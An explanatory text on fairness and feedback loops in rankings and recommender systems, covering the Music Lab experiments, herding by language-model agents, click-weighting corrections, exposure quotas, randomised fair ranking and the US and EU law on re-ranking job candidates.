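A real market runs only once, so nobody can check whether a hit song would have succeeded a second time. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts got around this by running several copies of the same market at once. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a website popular with American teenagers, could listen to songs, rate them and download them for free.

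The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, which saw no information about other people's choices. The rest joined one of eight "worlds", where they could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Each world had about 700 participants, and every song started with zero downloads.

In the first version of the experiment, the website showed the songs in a grid, in a different random order for each participant. In the second, it showed them in a single column, and in the eight worlds it put the most downloaded songs at the top.

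In both versions, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the website listed songs by popularity. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Position probably explains part of the difference between the two versions, since at least half of the participants listened to no more than one song. But the layout also changed from a grid to a column, and the share of women among the participants rose from 36 to 74 percent. The sorted lists also displayed download counts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a high position from that of a high download count.

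### How far good songs recovered

Music Lab's early hits later lost some of their advantage. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the songs' popularity in each half with their popularity in the independent group. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the later half matched the independent group more closely than the earlier half did.

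With the grid, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, close to the 0.79 or so that a sample of the same size from the independent group would have reached. With the sorted list, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with a benchmark of 0.75. Van de Rijt considers both recoveries close to complete, but the sorted list was still 0.09 below its benchmark, while the grid was only about 0.01 below.

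Whether an inferior option keeps its lead depends on how strongly people follow the crowd. In van de Rijt's example, only 15 percent of people would choose option A over option B on their own, but 95 percent of the first choosers happen to pick A. If the next people weigh their own taste and the crowd's choices equally, 55 percent pick A. That is still a majority, but it lowers A's overall share, so the people after them feel less pressure to choose A. The inferior option keeps its lead only if its share of new choices is at least as large as its share of past ones.

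In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a study with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts gave good songs a much worse setback. After a start-up period, they reversed the download counts in two worlds, so that the most popular song appeared at the bottom of the list with the lowest count. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the song that had been most popular recovered. According to van de Rijt, later participants downloaded it more than the song that had taken its place, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

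These recoveries depended on people being able to find the unpopular songs. Van de Rijt's argument applies only where nothing limits access to less popular options, and he names limited shelf space and media attention as exceptions. A long ranked list is another exception, because a recruiter who reads 25 profiles out of thousands can't correct a mistake about someone in 500th place. Ana also keeps her lead over Ben even though their customers ignore one another's choices, because position alone brings her 62.5 percent of the clicks in every round.

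### Language-model agents in the same market

An October 2026 paper, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the Music Lab design with 168,480 agents running on 13 language models. It used 48 newly generated songs, so no model could have seen them in training. Each agent saw the titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Each model had one independent world, eight worlds that showed earlier agents' recommendation counts beside titles in random order, and eight that showed the counts and sorted the titles by them.

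Kullback–Leibler divergence was used to measure how far each world's recommendations were from the independent ones. The agents' average divergence was about nine times the human level when they saw only the counts, and about four times when the list was also sorted. Sorting increased divergence for 12 of the 13 models, but the ratio fell because human divergence increased by a larger factor. People's stronger position bias may explain their larger increase.

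The result for unsorted lists shows that counts alone can produce herding. Each agent saw the titles in a new random order, so no song gained from its position. Shuffling the options can reduce a single agent's position bias, but a developer would also have to hide the counts to stop this loop.

The models also recovered less reliably than people. With sorted lists, their later choices were on average no closer to the independent ranking than their earlier choices. In all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent world did.

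With sorted lists, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, diverged more than eight times as much. Models that scored higher on a general capability test tended to diverge less, so the strongest current models may herd less than most of those tested.

The comparison with people is only approximate because the tasks differed. People listened to songs by real bands, chose how many to hear and decided whether to download them. The agents read lyrics, had to pick exactly four songs and made recommendations. Letting agents pick 12 songs instead of four reduced the herding, so the limit on how many songs they could examine contributed to it. The researchers say they would need to give people the same task to rule out these differences as the explanation.

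### A simulation with film recommendations

Feedback can also affect the people who use a recommendation system, especially those in a minority. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated this with about a million film ratings from 4,331 men and 1,709 women, where men gave about three quarters of the ratings.

In each of 20 rounds, the program recommended films to every user, simulated which film the user would pick and added it to the user's record. Films higher in the list were more likely to be picked. The researchers tested three recommendation methods, one of which offered each user the most popular films they had not yet rated.

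With all three methods, the average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round, and the recommendations across all users included fewer different films. The genre mix in women's records moved further from its starting point than the mix in men's. It also moved closer to the original average for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings.

Mansoury and colleagues give a simple formula for the growth in popularity. If a data set has D ratings, and the system adds K new ones for films that are more popular than the average by an amount θ, the average popularity rises by:

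K × θ / (D + K)

If there are 1,000 old ratings and 100 new ones, and the recommended films have 50 more ratings than average, the average rises by about 4.5. The next recommendations start from that higher average. The formula assumes that recommended films are always more popular than average, so it can describe how the bias builds up but can't explain why it exists.

The simulated users chose films only by their place in the list and never searched. Real users would probably resist the list's influence more. The simulation changed the system's record of the women's tastes, not the tastes themselves, but a system that works from a distorted record will recommend less suitable films. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that other simulations also found that popular items became more popular and unpopular ones less popular.

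### Weighting clicks by position

A system can correct for position with inverse-propensity weighting, which divides each click by the chance that a user looked at the position where it happened. If one user in ten looks at tenth place, a click there counts as ten clicks.

Under the examination model, the expected number of clicks per search for an item in position j is v(j) × r, where r is its relevance. Dividing by v(j) leaves r at every position. For Ben, 30 percent divided by 0.6 is 50 percent, the same as for Ana.

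With this correction and the same update rule, Ana's score after three rounds is 0.501 and Ben's is 0.500. The weighting has removed almost all of the error, but sorting by score still puts Ana first every time. Ben gets more exposure only if the system also shares the top place between near-equals.

In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) tested click weighting on simulated clicks, for which they knew the true relevance of every result. A program that learned from raw clicks hardly improved with more data, because more clicks reduce random error but not position bias. A program that learned from weighted clicks kept improving and approached the performance of one trained on human relevance ratings.

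However, weighting also magnifies chance errors. Suppose an item suits half of all users. In 100 searches, it gets about 50 clicks in first place but only about five in tenth place, each counted as ten. Both estimates of its relevance average 0.50, but the typical error is 0.05 for first place and 0.22 for tenth. In the simulation, raw clicks worked better than weighted ones when there was little data. Joachims and colleagues reduced this problem by setting a maximum weight.

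The weights also have to suit the list. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) used weights that rose from 1 for the first position to only 2.51 for the tenth. The researchers had first tried to learn from a search engine's clicks how likely users were to examine each position, but the estimates did not fall at lower positions as expected. They suggest that page layout, invalid clicks and deliberate manipulation had distorted the data. Joachims and colleagues found that weights that were too small still worked better than none, but weights that were too large could do harm.

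They also tried the method on a live search engine for scientific articles, estimating attention by swapping results at random, as Thumbtack did. The ranking trained on weighted clicks did significantly better than the engine's existing hand-tuned one.

Weighting clicks cannot help an item that nobody could have seen, such as a candidate the software drops before ranking, because the item has no clicks to weight.

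### When users undervalue one group

Clicks also reflect users' prejudices. *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness* (Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people judge equally good items differently because of the items' group. It represents this "group membership bias" by a factor β. If β is 0.8, an applicant who suits 50 percent of employers gets interest from only 40 percent of those who see the profile.

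Weighting by position doesn't remove this bias, because the bias reduces an applicant's clicks by the same factor, β, at every position. The expected number of clicks is now v(j) × β × r, and dividing by v(j) leaves β × r. Joachims and colleagues show that accidental clicks on irrelevant results don't change which ranking comes out best, as long as they are equally common for all irrelevant results. Prejudice lowers the clicks of only one group, so it does change which ranking comes out best.

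The error also affects a merit-proportional ranking. Suppose groups A and B are equally relevant and start with equal exposure, but employers value B at 0.8 times its true relevance. After each round, the system allocates exposure in proportion to relevance estimated from the latest clicks. The table shows B's exposure divided by A's, assuming the list is long enough to allow these ratios.

| Round | Using raw clicks | Using clicks weighted by position |
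|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

With raw clicks, the system treats B's lower exposure as lower relevance and reduces that exposure further in each round. Weighting the clicks stops this decline but leaves B with 20 percent less exposure than A, although the two groups are equally relevant. In both cases, exposure matches the system's own estimates, so the ranking appears fair.

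Dividing the clicks by β as well would restore the ratio to 1.00, but β is hard to measure. A website can measure the effect of position by moving a photographer from first place to second and counting the lost clicks, but it cannot run a similar test for β because it cannot change a real applicant's group.

Vardasbi and colleagues therefore assume that the true relevance scores of the two groups have the same distribution, which they argue is reasonable unless there is good reason to think the groups differ. They try different values of β, divide the undervalued group's scores by each one, and keep the value that makes the two distributions most alike.

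The method assumes that the groups are equally relevant across many searches taken together. If it assumed this for each search separately, merit-proportional exposure would become equal exposure. Pooling the searches allows one group to be more relevant for some jobs and less relevant for others. But the method needs searches with a similar level of prejudice, and it still treats the groups as equally relevant overall.

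The researchers tested the correction by adding artificial bias to real data, including men's and women's scores in an Indian university entrance exam. With β set to 0.6, the undervalued group's target exposure, relative to the other group's, was 60 percent of what it should have been. The correction raised this to 90 percent. It estimated β as 0.55, slightly overstating the prejudice, probably because the two groups' real scores were distributed slightly differently. Results were similar on the other data sets. Since the researchers added the bias themselves, the tests do not measure how much real employers undervalue anyone.

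If the assumption is wrong, the correction can create a new error. Suppose employers are unprejudiced but group B suits 10 percent fewer of them. The method would estimate β as about 0.9 and raise B's scores until the difference disappeared. If B were instead 25 percent more relevant and employers undervalued it by a factor of 0.8, the clicks would look equal and the method would change nothing. To tell these cases apart, a company needs evidence from outside its click data, such as how employers respond to identical résumés under different names.

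## Ways to share exposure, and what they cost

Designers can share exposure more evenly by reserving places for each group throughout the list, by varying the order from one search to the next, or by tracking each item's attention over time and moving up those that have received too little. All of these methods sometimes put a lower-scoring item above a higher-scoring one. This makes the list worse for readers, and how much worse depends mainly on how far apart the scores are.

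### Quotas throughout the list

A quota for the whole first page would let a system put every woman at the bottom of that page. Prefix quotas prevent this by applying to the first place, the first two places, the first three and so on.

FA*IR (2017) sets a minimum number of candidates from one protected group, such as women, for each point in the list. The designer chooses the group's target share and a significance level, as in a statistical test. The program assumes that each place goes to a protected candidate with a probability equal to the target share, then calculates the smallest number of protected candidates that chance could plausibly produce from the top of the list down to each position. It fills the list from the top with the highest scorers, choosing the best protected candidate whenever the minimum requires one. If the pool has too few protected candidates, the list may fall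 below the minimum further down.

This rule is lenient near the top. With a target of one half and a significance level of 10 percent, it requires no women in the first three places, at least one in the first four and at least two in the first seven. It would therefore not reorder the six applicants for the software job, where the three men each scored slightly higher than the three women. Three men would take the top three places by chance one time in eight, which is more than 10 percent, so the rule allows it. The women still get only 55 percent as much exposure as the men.

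Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) describe a stricter rule they developed at LinkedIn in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. The designer sets a target share for every group, for instance its share of the qualified candidates. If a group's target is p, the first k positions must contain at least p × k of its members, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up. At each position, the program checks whether any group is about to fall below its minimum. If so, it picks the highest scorer from the groups at risk. Otherwise it picks the highest scorer from the groups still below their maximum.

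With a target of one half for each group, this rule makes the six applicants alternate by group, starting with a man. This raises the exposure ratio from 0.55 to 0.75.

With four or more groups, two can need the same place to meet their minimums, and one then falls short. Geyik and colleagues therefore also propose versions that look ahead. Their example has only three groups, with targets of 55, 30 and 15 percent. The first nine places hold five members of the largest group, three of the second and one of the smallest. No group needs the tenth place to meet its minimum. The largest group will need another place at position 11 and the smallest not until position 14, so the cautious version gives the tenth place to the largest group.

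When LinkedIn tested its approach on live searches in Talent Search, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, with no statistically significant change in the company's business measures. LinkedIn then introduced it for all users of its Recruiter product worldwide. This is good evidence that a large company can re-rank candidates without driving its customers away. But LinkedIn measured the make-up of its lists and its own business results, not who got interviews or jobs.

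### A hiring experiment with LinkedIn's rule

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested whether LinkedIn's rule changes whom employers choose. They recruited 1,079 people online to act as employers hiring for shopping, event staffing and help with moving house. For each job, participants saw ten candidates and ranked their top four.

The researchers took the candidates from real TaskRabbit searches and gave them new names. Each list had seven men and three women. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's order, some a random order, and some one from LinkedIn's rule with a target of 42 percent women, the share among TaskRabbit's workers. In one list, TaskRabbit had put the women in the last three places. LinkedIn's rule moves them to third, fifth and eighth, which raises their exposure ratio on the logarithmic curve from 0.58 to 0.84.

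Sühr and colleagues found that the fairer order generally increased the number of women chosen. It helped less in jobs where employers persistently preferred one gender, and when the women's profiles looked different from the men's, for example because the women had completed fewer tasks. When employers already chose men and women at equal rates, the fairer order did not increase the number of women chosen.

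Some participants deliberately departed from the ranking. A few chose people from the bottom to give inexperienced candidates a chance. Others knowingly favoured one gender for one job and tried to make up for it in another. A ranking algorithm can change which candidates employers notice, but it has much less control over whom they choose.

The participants were not hiring anyone, and all ten candidates fit on one page. Position may matter more in a real list of hundreds, where moving someone up can determine whether an employer sees them. The researchers also chose lists in which women ranked low, so the results do not show how much the rule would help in a typical search.

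### Randomised ranking by linear program

Prefix quotas still produce one fixed order, and no fixed order gives the six applicants exactly equal exposure. Singh and Joachims instead calculate how often each applicant should appear in each position.

A program that compared every possible order would have 720 to check for six applicants and more than two quintillion for twenty. Singh and Joachims avoid this by working with a table of probabilities, P, in which P(i, j) is the chance that applicant i appears in position j. Six applicants need only 36 numbers and twenty need 400. The method has four steps:

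1. List the applicants' relevances, u, and the attention each position gets, v.
2. Find the table P that gives readers the highest expected quality while meeting the fairness target.
3. Split P into a set of ordinary rankings, each with a weight.
4. For each user, draw one of those rankings at random, with a probability equal to its weight.

In the second step, the program maximises uᵀPv, which is shorthand for:

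Quality = Σ u(i) · P(i, j) · v(j), summed over every applicant i and position j

The probabilities must add up to 1 for each applicant, because everyone appears somewhere, and for each position, because it holds one person. For equal exposure, the designer adds the condition that men and women have the same average exposure. The formula and the conditions only add up multiples of the unknown probabilities, so this is a linear program, and standard software can find the best solution.

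To split the table, the program finds an order in which every placement has a probability above zero, and gives that order a weight equal to the smallest of those probabilities. It then subtracts the weight from each of those probabilities and repeats until nothing is left. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that this always works, and 26 orders are enough for any table with six applicants.

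For the six applicants, one of the best solutions is to alternate men and women, with a man first in half of the searches and a woman first in the other half. Singh and Joachims measured quality by discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which weights relevance by the logarithmic curve. DCG fell only from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or about 0.4 percent.

The next table compares the methods for the six applicants, using the logarithmic curve. In the merit-proportional rows, exposure must be proportional to relevance instead of equal, first for the two groups and then for each person.

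| Method | Orders shown (M = man, W = woman) | Women's exposure divided by men's | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by score | M M M W W W | 0.55 | 0% |
| Minimum based on chance | M M M W W W | 0.55 | 0% |
| LinkedIn's rule | M W M W M W | 0.75 | 0.2% |
| Merit-proportional, by group | M W M W M W in 57% of searches, W M W M W M in 43% | 0.96 | 0.4% |
| Merit-proportional, by person | A mixture of several orders | 0.96 | 0.7% |
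| Equal exposure, by group | M W M W M W in 50% of searches, W M W M W M in 50% | 1.00 | 0.4% |

### When the cost is large

Fairness costs little in this example because the applicants are almost equally relevant, so swapping them barely changes the quality of the list.

In Singh and Joachims's very unequal version of the example, the men suit about 80 percent of employers and the women about 2 percent. Equal exposure ignores relevance, so it produces the same alternating lists as before. About every other person listed now suits almost no employer, and quality falls by 21 percent. If one group had all the relevant people and the other kept growing, quality would approach zero.

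Sharing exposure can also make rankings much worse on real data. Heuss and colleagues tested merit-proportional exposure on searches for academic articles, where a typical list had about 32 articles, only four or five of them relevant. On a scale where a perfect order scores 1, the quality of the top ten fell from 0.370 to 0.279. A random order scored 0.249, so the fair ranking lost most of the search engine's improvement over random. This was probably because the engine's relevance estimates entitled many irrelevant articles to substantial exposure. When the researchers ranked whole lists rather than only ten places, quality fell less, from 0.348 to 0.302.

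Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on what the list is for. Singh and Joachims note that someone looking for a particular library book has little reason to accept a worse list so that other books get exposure, while job applicants have a stronger claim to it.

The linear program also becomes hard to compute for large lists, since 1,000 candidates give it a million unknown probabilities. Yang, Xu and Ai (2023), in *Vertical Allocation-based Fair Exposure Amortizing in Ranking*, call the method mostly infeasible for large numbers of items. Heuss and colleagues reduced the problem by calculating probabilities only for the places users will see. With 1,000 candidates and a page of 25, that leaves 25,000 unknowns.

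### Balancing attention over time

Biega and colleagues do not draw lots. Their program keeps an account for each item and tries to minimise:

Unfairness = Σ |A(i) − R(i)|, summed over all items

A(i) is the attention item i has received over all searches so far, and R(i) is its relevance added up over the same searches. The program scales attention and relevance so that each adds up to 1 across the items in a search. Before each new search, it looks for the order that makes the total as small as possible. The designer can set a quality floor, such as 80 percent of the quality of the list sorted by relevance.

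Suppose two applicants, Carla and Dev, deserve 52 and 48 percent of employers' attention. On the logarithmic curve, first place gets about 61 percent of the attention in a list of two. Without a quality floor, the method works like this:

| Search | Shown first | Carla's attention so far | Carla's fair share so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carla | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 2 | Dev | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 3 | Carla | 1.61 | 1.56 |
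| 4 | Dev | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| 5 | Carla | 2.61 | 2.60 |

In the long run, Carla comes first in about 59 percent of searches. Sorting by score would put her first every time.

Biega and colleagues tested the method on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as relevance. They repeated one search 20,000 times and assumed that the top listing got all the attention. Sorting by rating made unfairness grow steadily. When they used the method without a quality floor, unfairness returned almost to zero each time every listing had taken a turn at the top. Many listings had the same rating, so the method could often rearrange them without loss of quality.

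A quality floor can stop the method from working. In a test with invented data where relevance fell steeply down the list, a floor of 50 percent was enough to keep the original order in place. The method also takes many searches to even out attention, so someone who appears in only a few may never get back the attention they are owed.

Finding the best order before every search takes a lot of computing. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method, FairCo, by Morik and colleagues. FairCo adds a bonus to each item's relevance in proportion to the item's shortfall in exposure, then sorts by the total. A larger bonus makes up the shortfall sooner but gives readers a less relevant ranking.

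Sharing exposure reduces ranking quality less when users want different things. Yang and colleagues give an example with three shoppers and three products that are equally relevant on average, but each shopper has a different favourite. A system can put each shopper's favourite first, which gives every product the top place once without any loss of quality in that place. To do this, the system fills first place for all the shoppers before it moves on to second place. It therefore has to know in advance who will see the lists, as a shop does when it sends marketing emails.

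Yang and colleagues also let the designer guarantee each item only part of its proportional share of exposure, such as half. The system then allocates the rest by relevance alone.

### Equal or merit-proportional exposure

All these methods need a target, and the choice between equal and merit-proportional exposure depends largely on how far the designer trusts the scores.

Biega and colleagues defend proportional exposure by appealing to equity, the idea from economics and psychology that people should receive in proportion to what they contribute. They treat relevance as the best available measure of what a person or product deserves, so any prejudice in the relevance scores carries over into how exposure is shared.

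Equal exposure avoids this by ignoring the scores. It may also match many people's intuitions. Sühr and colleagues cite a study by Srivastava, Heidari and Krause in which online workers strongly preferred equal outcomes between groups to other definitions of fairness. When the stakes were high, though, the workers were likely to put accuracy first. But equal exposure ignores real differences in suitability, as in the list where every second applicant is unsuitable.

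Proportional exposure can also be impossible to achieve. Suppose one applicant suits every employer and five others each suit one employer in a hundred. Each of the five should get 1 percent as much exposure as the first applicant. But even if they always rank below that applicant, they average 46 percent as much on the logarithmic curve, because attention falls more slowly down the list than suitability does.

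Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, solve this problem by making the rule work in one direction. If item i is at least as relevant as item j, then:

Exposure(i) / Merit(i) ≤ Exposure(j) / Merit(j)

A stronger applicant may not get more than a proportional share of exposure relative to a weaker one, but a weaker applicant may get more than theirs. Sorting by score then counts as fair for the one good applicant and the five poor ones, but still unfair for the six nearly equal applicants.

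The designer also has to define merit, and nothing in the data shows which definition is right. In the 2019 paper, merit can be relevance, the square of relevance or its square root. If one applicant suits 80 percent of employers and another suits 20 percent, the first deserves four times as much exposure if merit is relevance, sixteen times as much if it is the square and twice as much if it is the square root.

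Proportional exposure can also make outcomes disproportionate to merit. Under the examination model, clicks equal exposure times relevance, so an applicant who is twice as relevant as another gets twice the exposure and four times the clicks. With equal exposure, the same applicant gets twice the clicks. People who want interviews or sales to be proportional to merit may therefore have more reason to support equal exposure than proportional exposure. Singh and Joachims's 2018 paper includes a related standard for groups, which requires each group's average clicks to be proportional to its average relevance.

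Both standards can reward people for manipulating the ranking. Patro and colleagues warn that if a ranking guarantees exposure to every listing, sellers can gain by posting copies. If two sellers have one listing each and exposure is split equally among listings, a seller who adds a duplicate raises their share from a half to two thirds. Dividing exposure among sellers instead of listings would remove this incentive, but under equal exposure a small shop would then get as much as a large chain with thousands of products.

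### Different needs for exposure

An equal share of exposure can be worth more to one seller than to another. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Equity vs. Equality* that a new brand may want people to notice it, while an established one mainly wants sales. Suppose one in ten people who see a product buy it, and both brands gain £10 from a sale. If the new brand also values each view at £1, it gains an average of £2 per view, while the established brand gains £1.

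Tu and colleagues propose ranking items so that each provider's total gain is in proportion to an agreed target. They tested this on data about video games, musical instruments, beer and local businesses. On the video game data, their measure of unfairness was 3,170 when FairCo balanced exposure alone and 0.093 when it used the providers' own priorities. Much of this difference is expected because the second version of FairCo was designed to meet the same goal that the researchers measured. They had no real data on the providers' priorities, so they invented them.

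Setting the targets would be the hard part. Tu and colleagues suggest that a platform could negotiate them with providers, and that merchants who pay higher promotional fees could expect greater returns. This would be selling exposure, which is hard to reconcile with the usual aims of fair ranking.

Fairer exposure does not always help a platform keep its users. Kishimoto and colleagues found that people with few matches on a Japanese dating platform were much more likely to leave. Making as many matches as possible gave popular users more than they needed and many others almost none. Equal or proportional exposure did not reliably solve the problem either, because people differ in how many matches they need to stay.

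The researchers simulated a market using data on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from the platform. Matches were rare, and FairCo kept fewer users than the method that maximised matches. The researchers' own method, which estimated how much each match would increase a person's chance of staying, kept the most. In another simulation with invented users, an equal-exposure version of FairCo did slightly better than the proportional version but still worse than the researchers' method. The researchers designed their method to keep users, so its success is not surprising. But the results weaken the business argument for fair exposure, though not the argument that people deserve a fair chance whether or not it helps the company.

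And on lists that determine whom to investigate or contact, more exposure can do harm.

### Unknown attention and missing group labels

A system can share attention accurately only if it knows how much each place in the list gets. Heuss and colleagues designed FELIX to avoid lists in which a standout item, such as a heavily cited article, changes the usual pattern of attention. The same table of probabilities can usually be split into ordinary rankings in several ways, so FELIX keeps the rankings without a standout item, recombines the others and splits them again, up to 20 times.

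FELIX reduced the chance of showing a top ten with a standout item from 39 to 20 percent on one set of academic searches and from 30 to 12 percent on another. Quality and measured fairness stayed about the same. FELIX avoids many of the doubtful lists, but it does not show how people read the ones that remain. It also cannot correct a curve that is wrong for every list, for instance after a company redesigns its website.

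Group-based methods also need group labels. Patro and colleagues note that platforms without them often guess from other data, and wrong guesses can cancel the correction entirely. Suppose a system mistakes the third man among the six applicants for a woman and the first woman for a man. LinkedIn's rule then alternates the labels as intended, but the real order is still three men followed by three women, and the highest-scoring woman has dropped from fourth place to fifth. The system records an exposure ratio of 0.75, when the true ratio is 0.55.

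### The objection to drawing lots

An applicant randomly placed last in an important search may lose an interview as a result, which can seem less fair than losing it to someone with a higher score.

The objection is strong when the scores show a real difference, but weak when the difference is too small to measure reliably. In that case, sorting also gives someone the low place for little reason, and it picks the same person every time. If an employer contacts only the first of two equally good applicants, a fixed order gives one a 100 percent chance of being contacted and the other none, while a lottery gives each a 50 percent chance.

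Still, a lottery is fair only before the draw or as an average over many searches. An applicant with one suitable vacancy gets one draw, with nothing to make up for bad luck. Singh and Joachims recommend tying the draw to the user's identity, so that an employer who repeats a search sees the same order. This is less confusing for the employer, but an unlucky applicant stays low in the ranking however often that employer repeats the search.

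Individual lists can also be very uneven even when exposure is equal on average. A system could show three men above three women in half of the searches and the women above the men in the other half. Both groups would get the same exposure, and quality would fall by only 0.6 percent, but no employer would see a mixed top three.

*Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) combines lotteries with quotas. "Ex post" means after the draw, so the aim is for every list to meet the quotas, not just the average of all lists. The method builds each list in blocks and randomly assigns the places within each block to groups. This gives different people a chance at the better places, while every reader still sees a mixture of groups.

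### Using group membership lawfully

In the United States, moving job candidates up or down because of their sex or race carries serious legal risk. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, protects men as well as women and white applicants as well as Black applicants. In June 2025, the Supreme Court confirmed in Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof.

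Since 1991, Title VII has also prohibited employers from adjusting scores or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Re-ranking applicants to meet a quota could fall under this ban, although a court would first have to decide whether the software's score counts as a test. The ban is part of the statute, so withdrawing the federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule would not remove it.

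European Union law leaves a little more room for measures that favour the under-represented sex. In Marschall (1997), the Court of Justice accepted a rule that gave equally qualified women priority for promotion, because it allowed exceptions for an individual man's circumstances. In Abrahamsson (2000), the court rejected a Swedish rule that could require a university to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. Both cases concerned hiring and promotion decisions, so they do not settle whether a platform may move women up a list that a recruiter then reads and judges.

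European data protection law also restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin. The EU's 2024 AI Act contains a narrow exception that lets developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, use this data to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough.

A designer can avoid much of this legal risk by ignoring group membership. Biega and colleagues' method needs no group labels because it balances attention between individuals, and a lottery among people with nearly equal scores doesn't need them either. For the six applicants, giving each person exposure in proportion to their own score raises the women's exposure ratio from 0.55 to 0.96 without anyone recording their sex. But if the scores underrate women, these methods do not correct that error.
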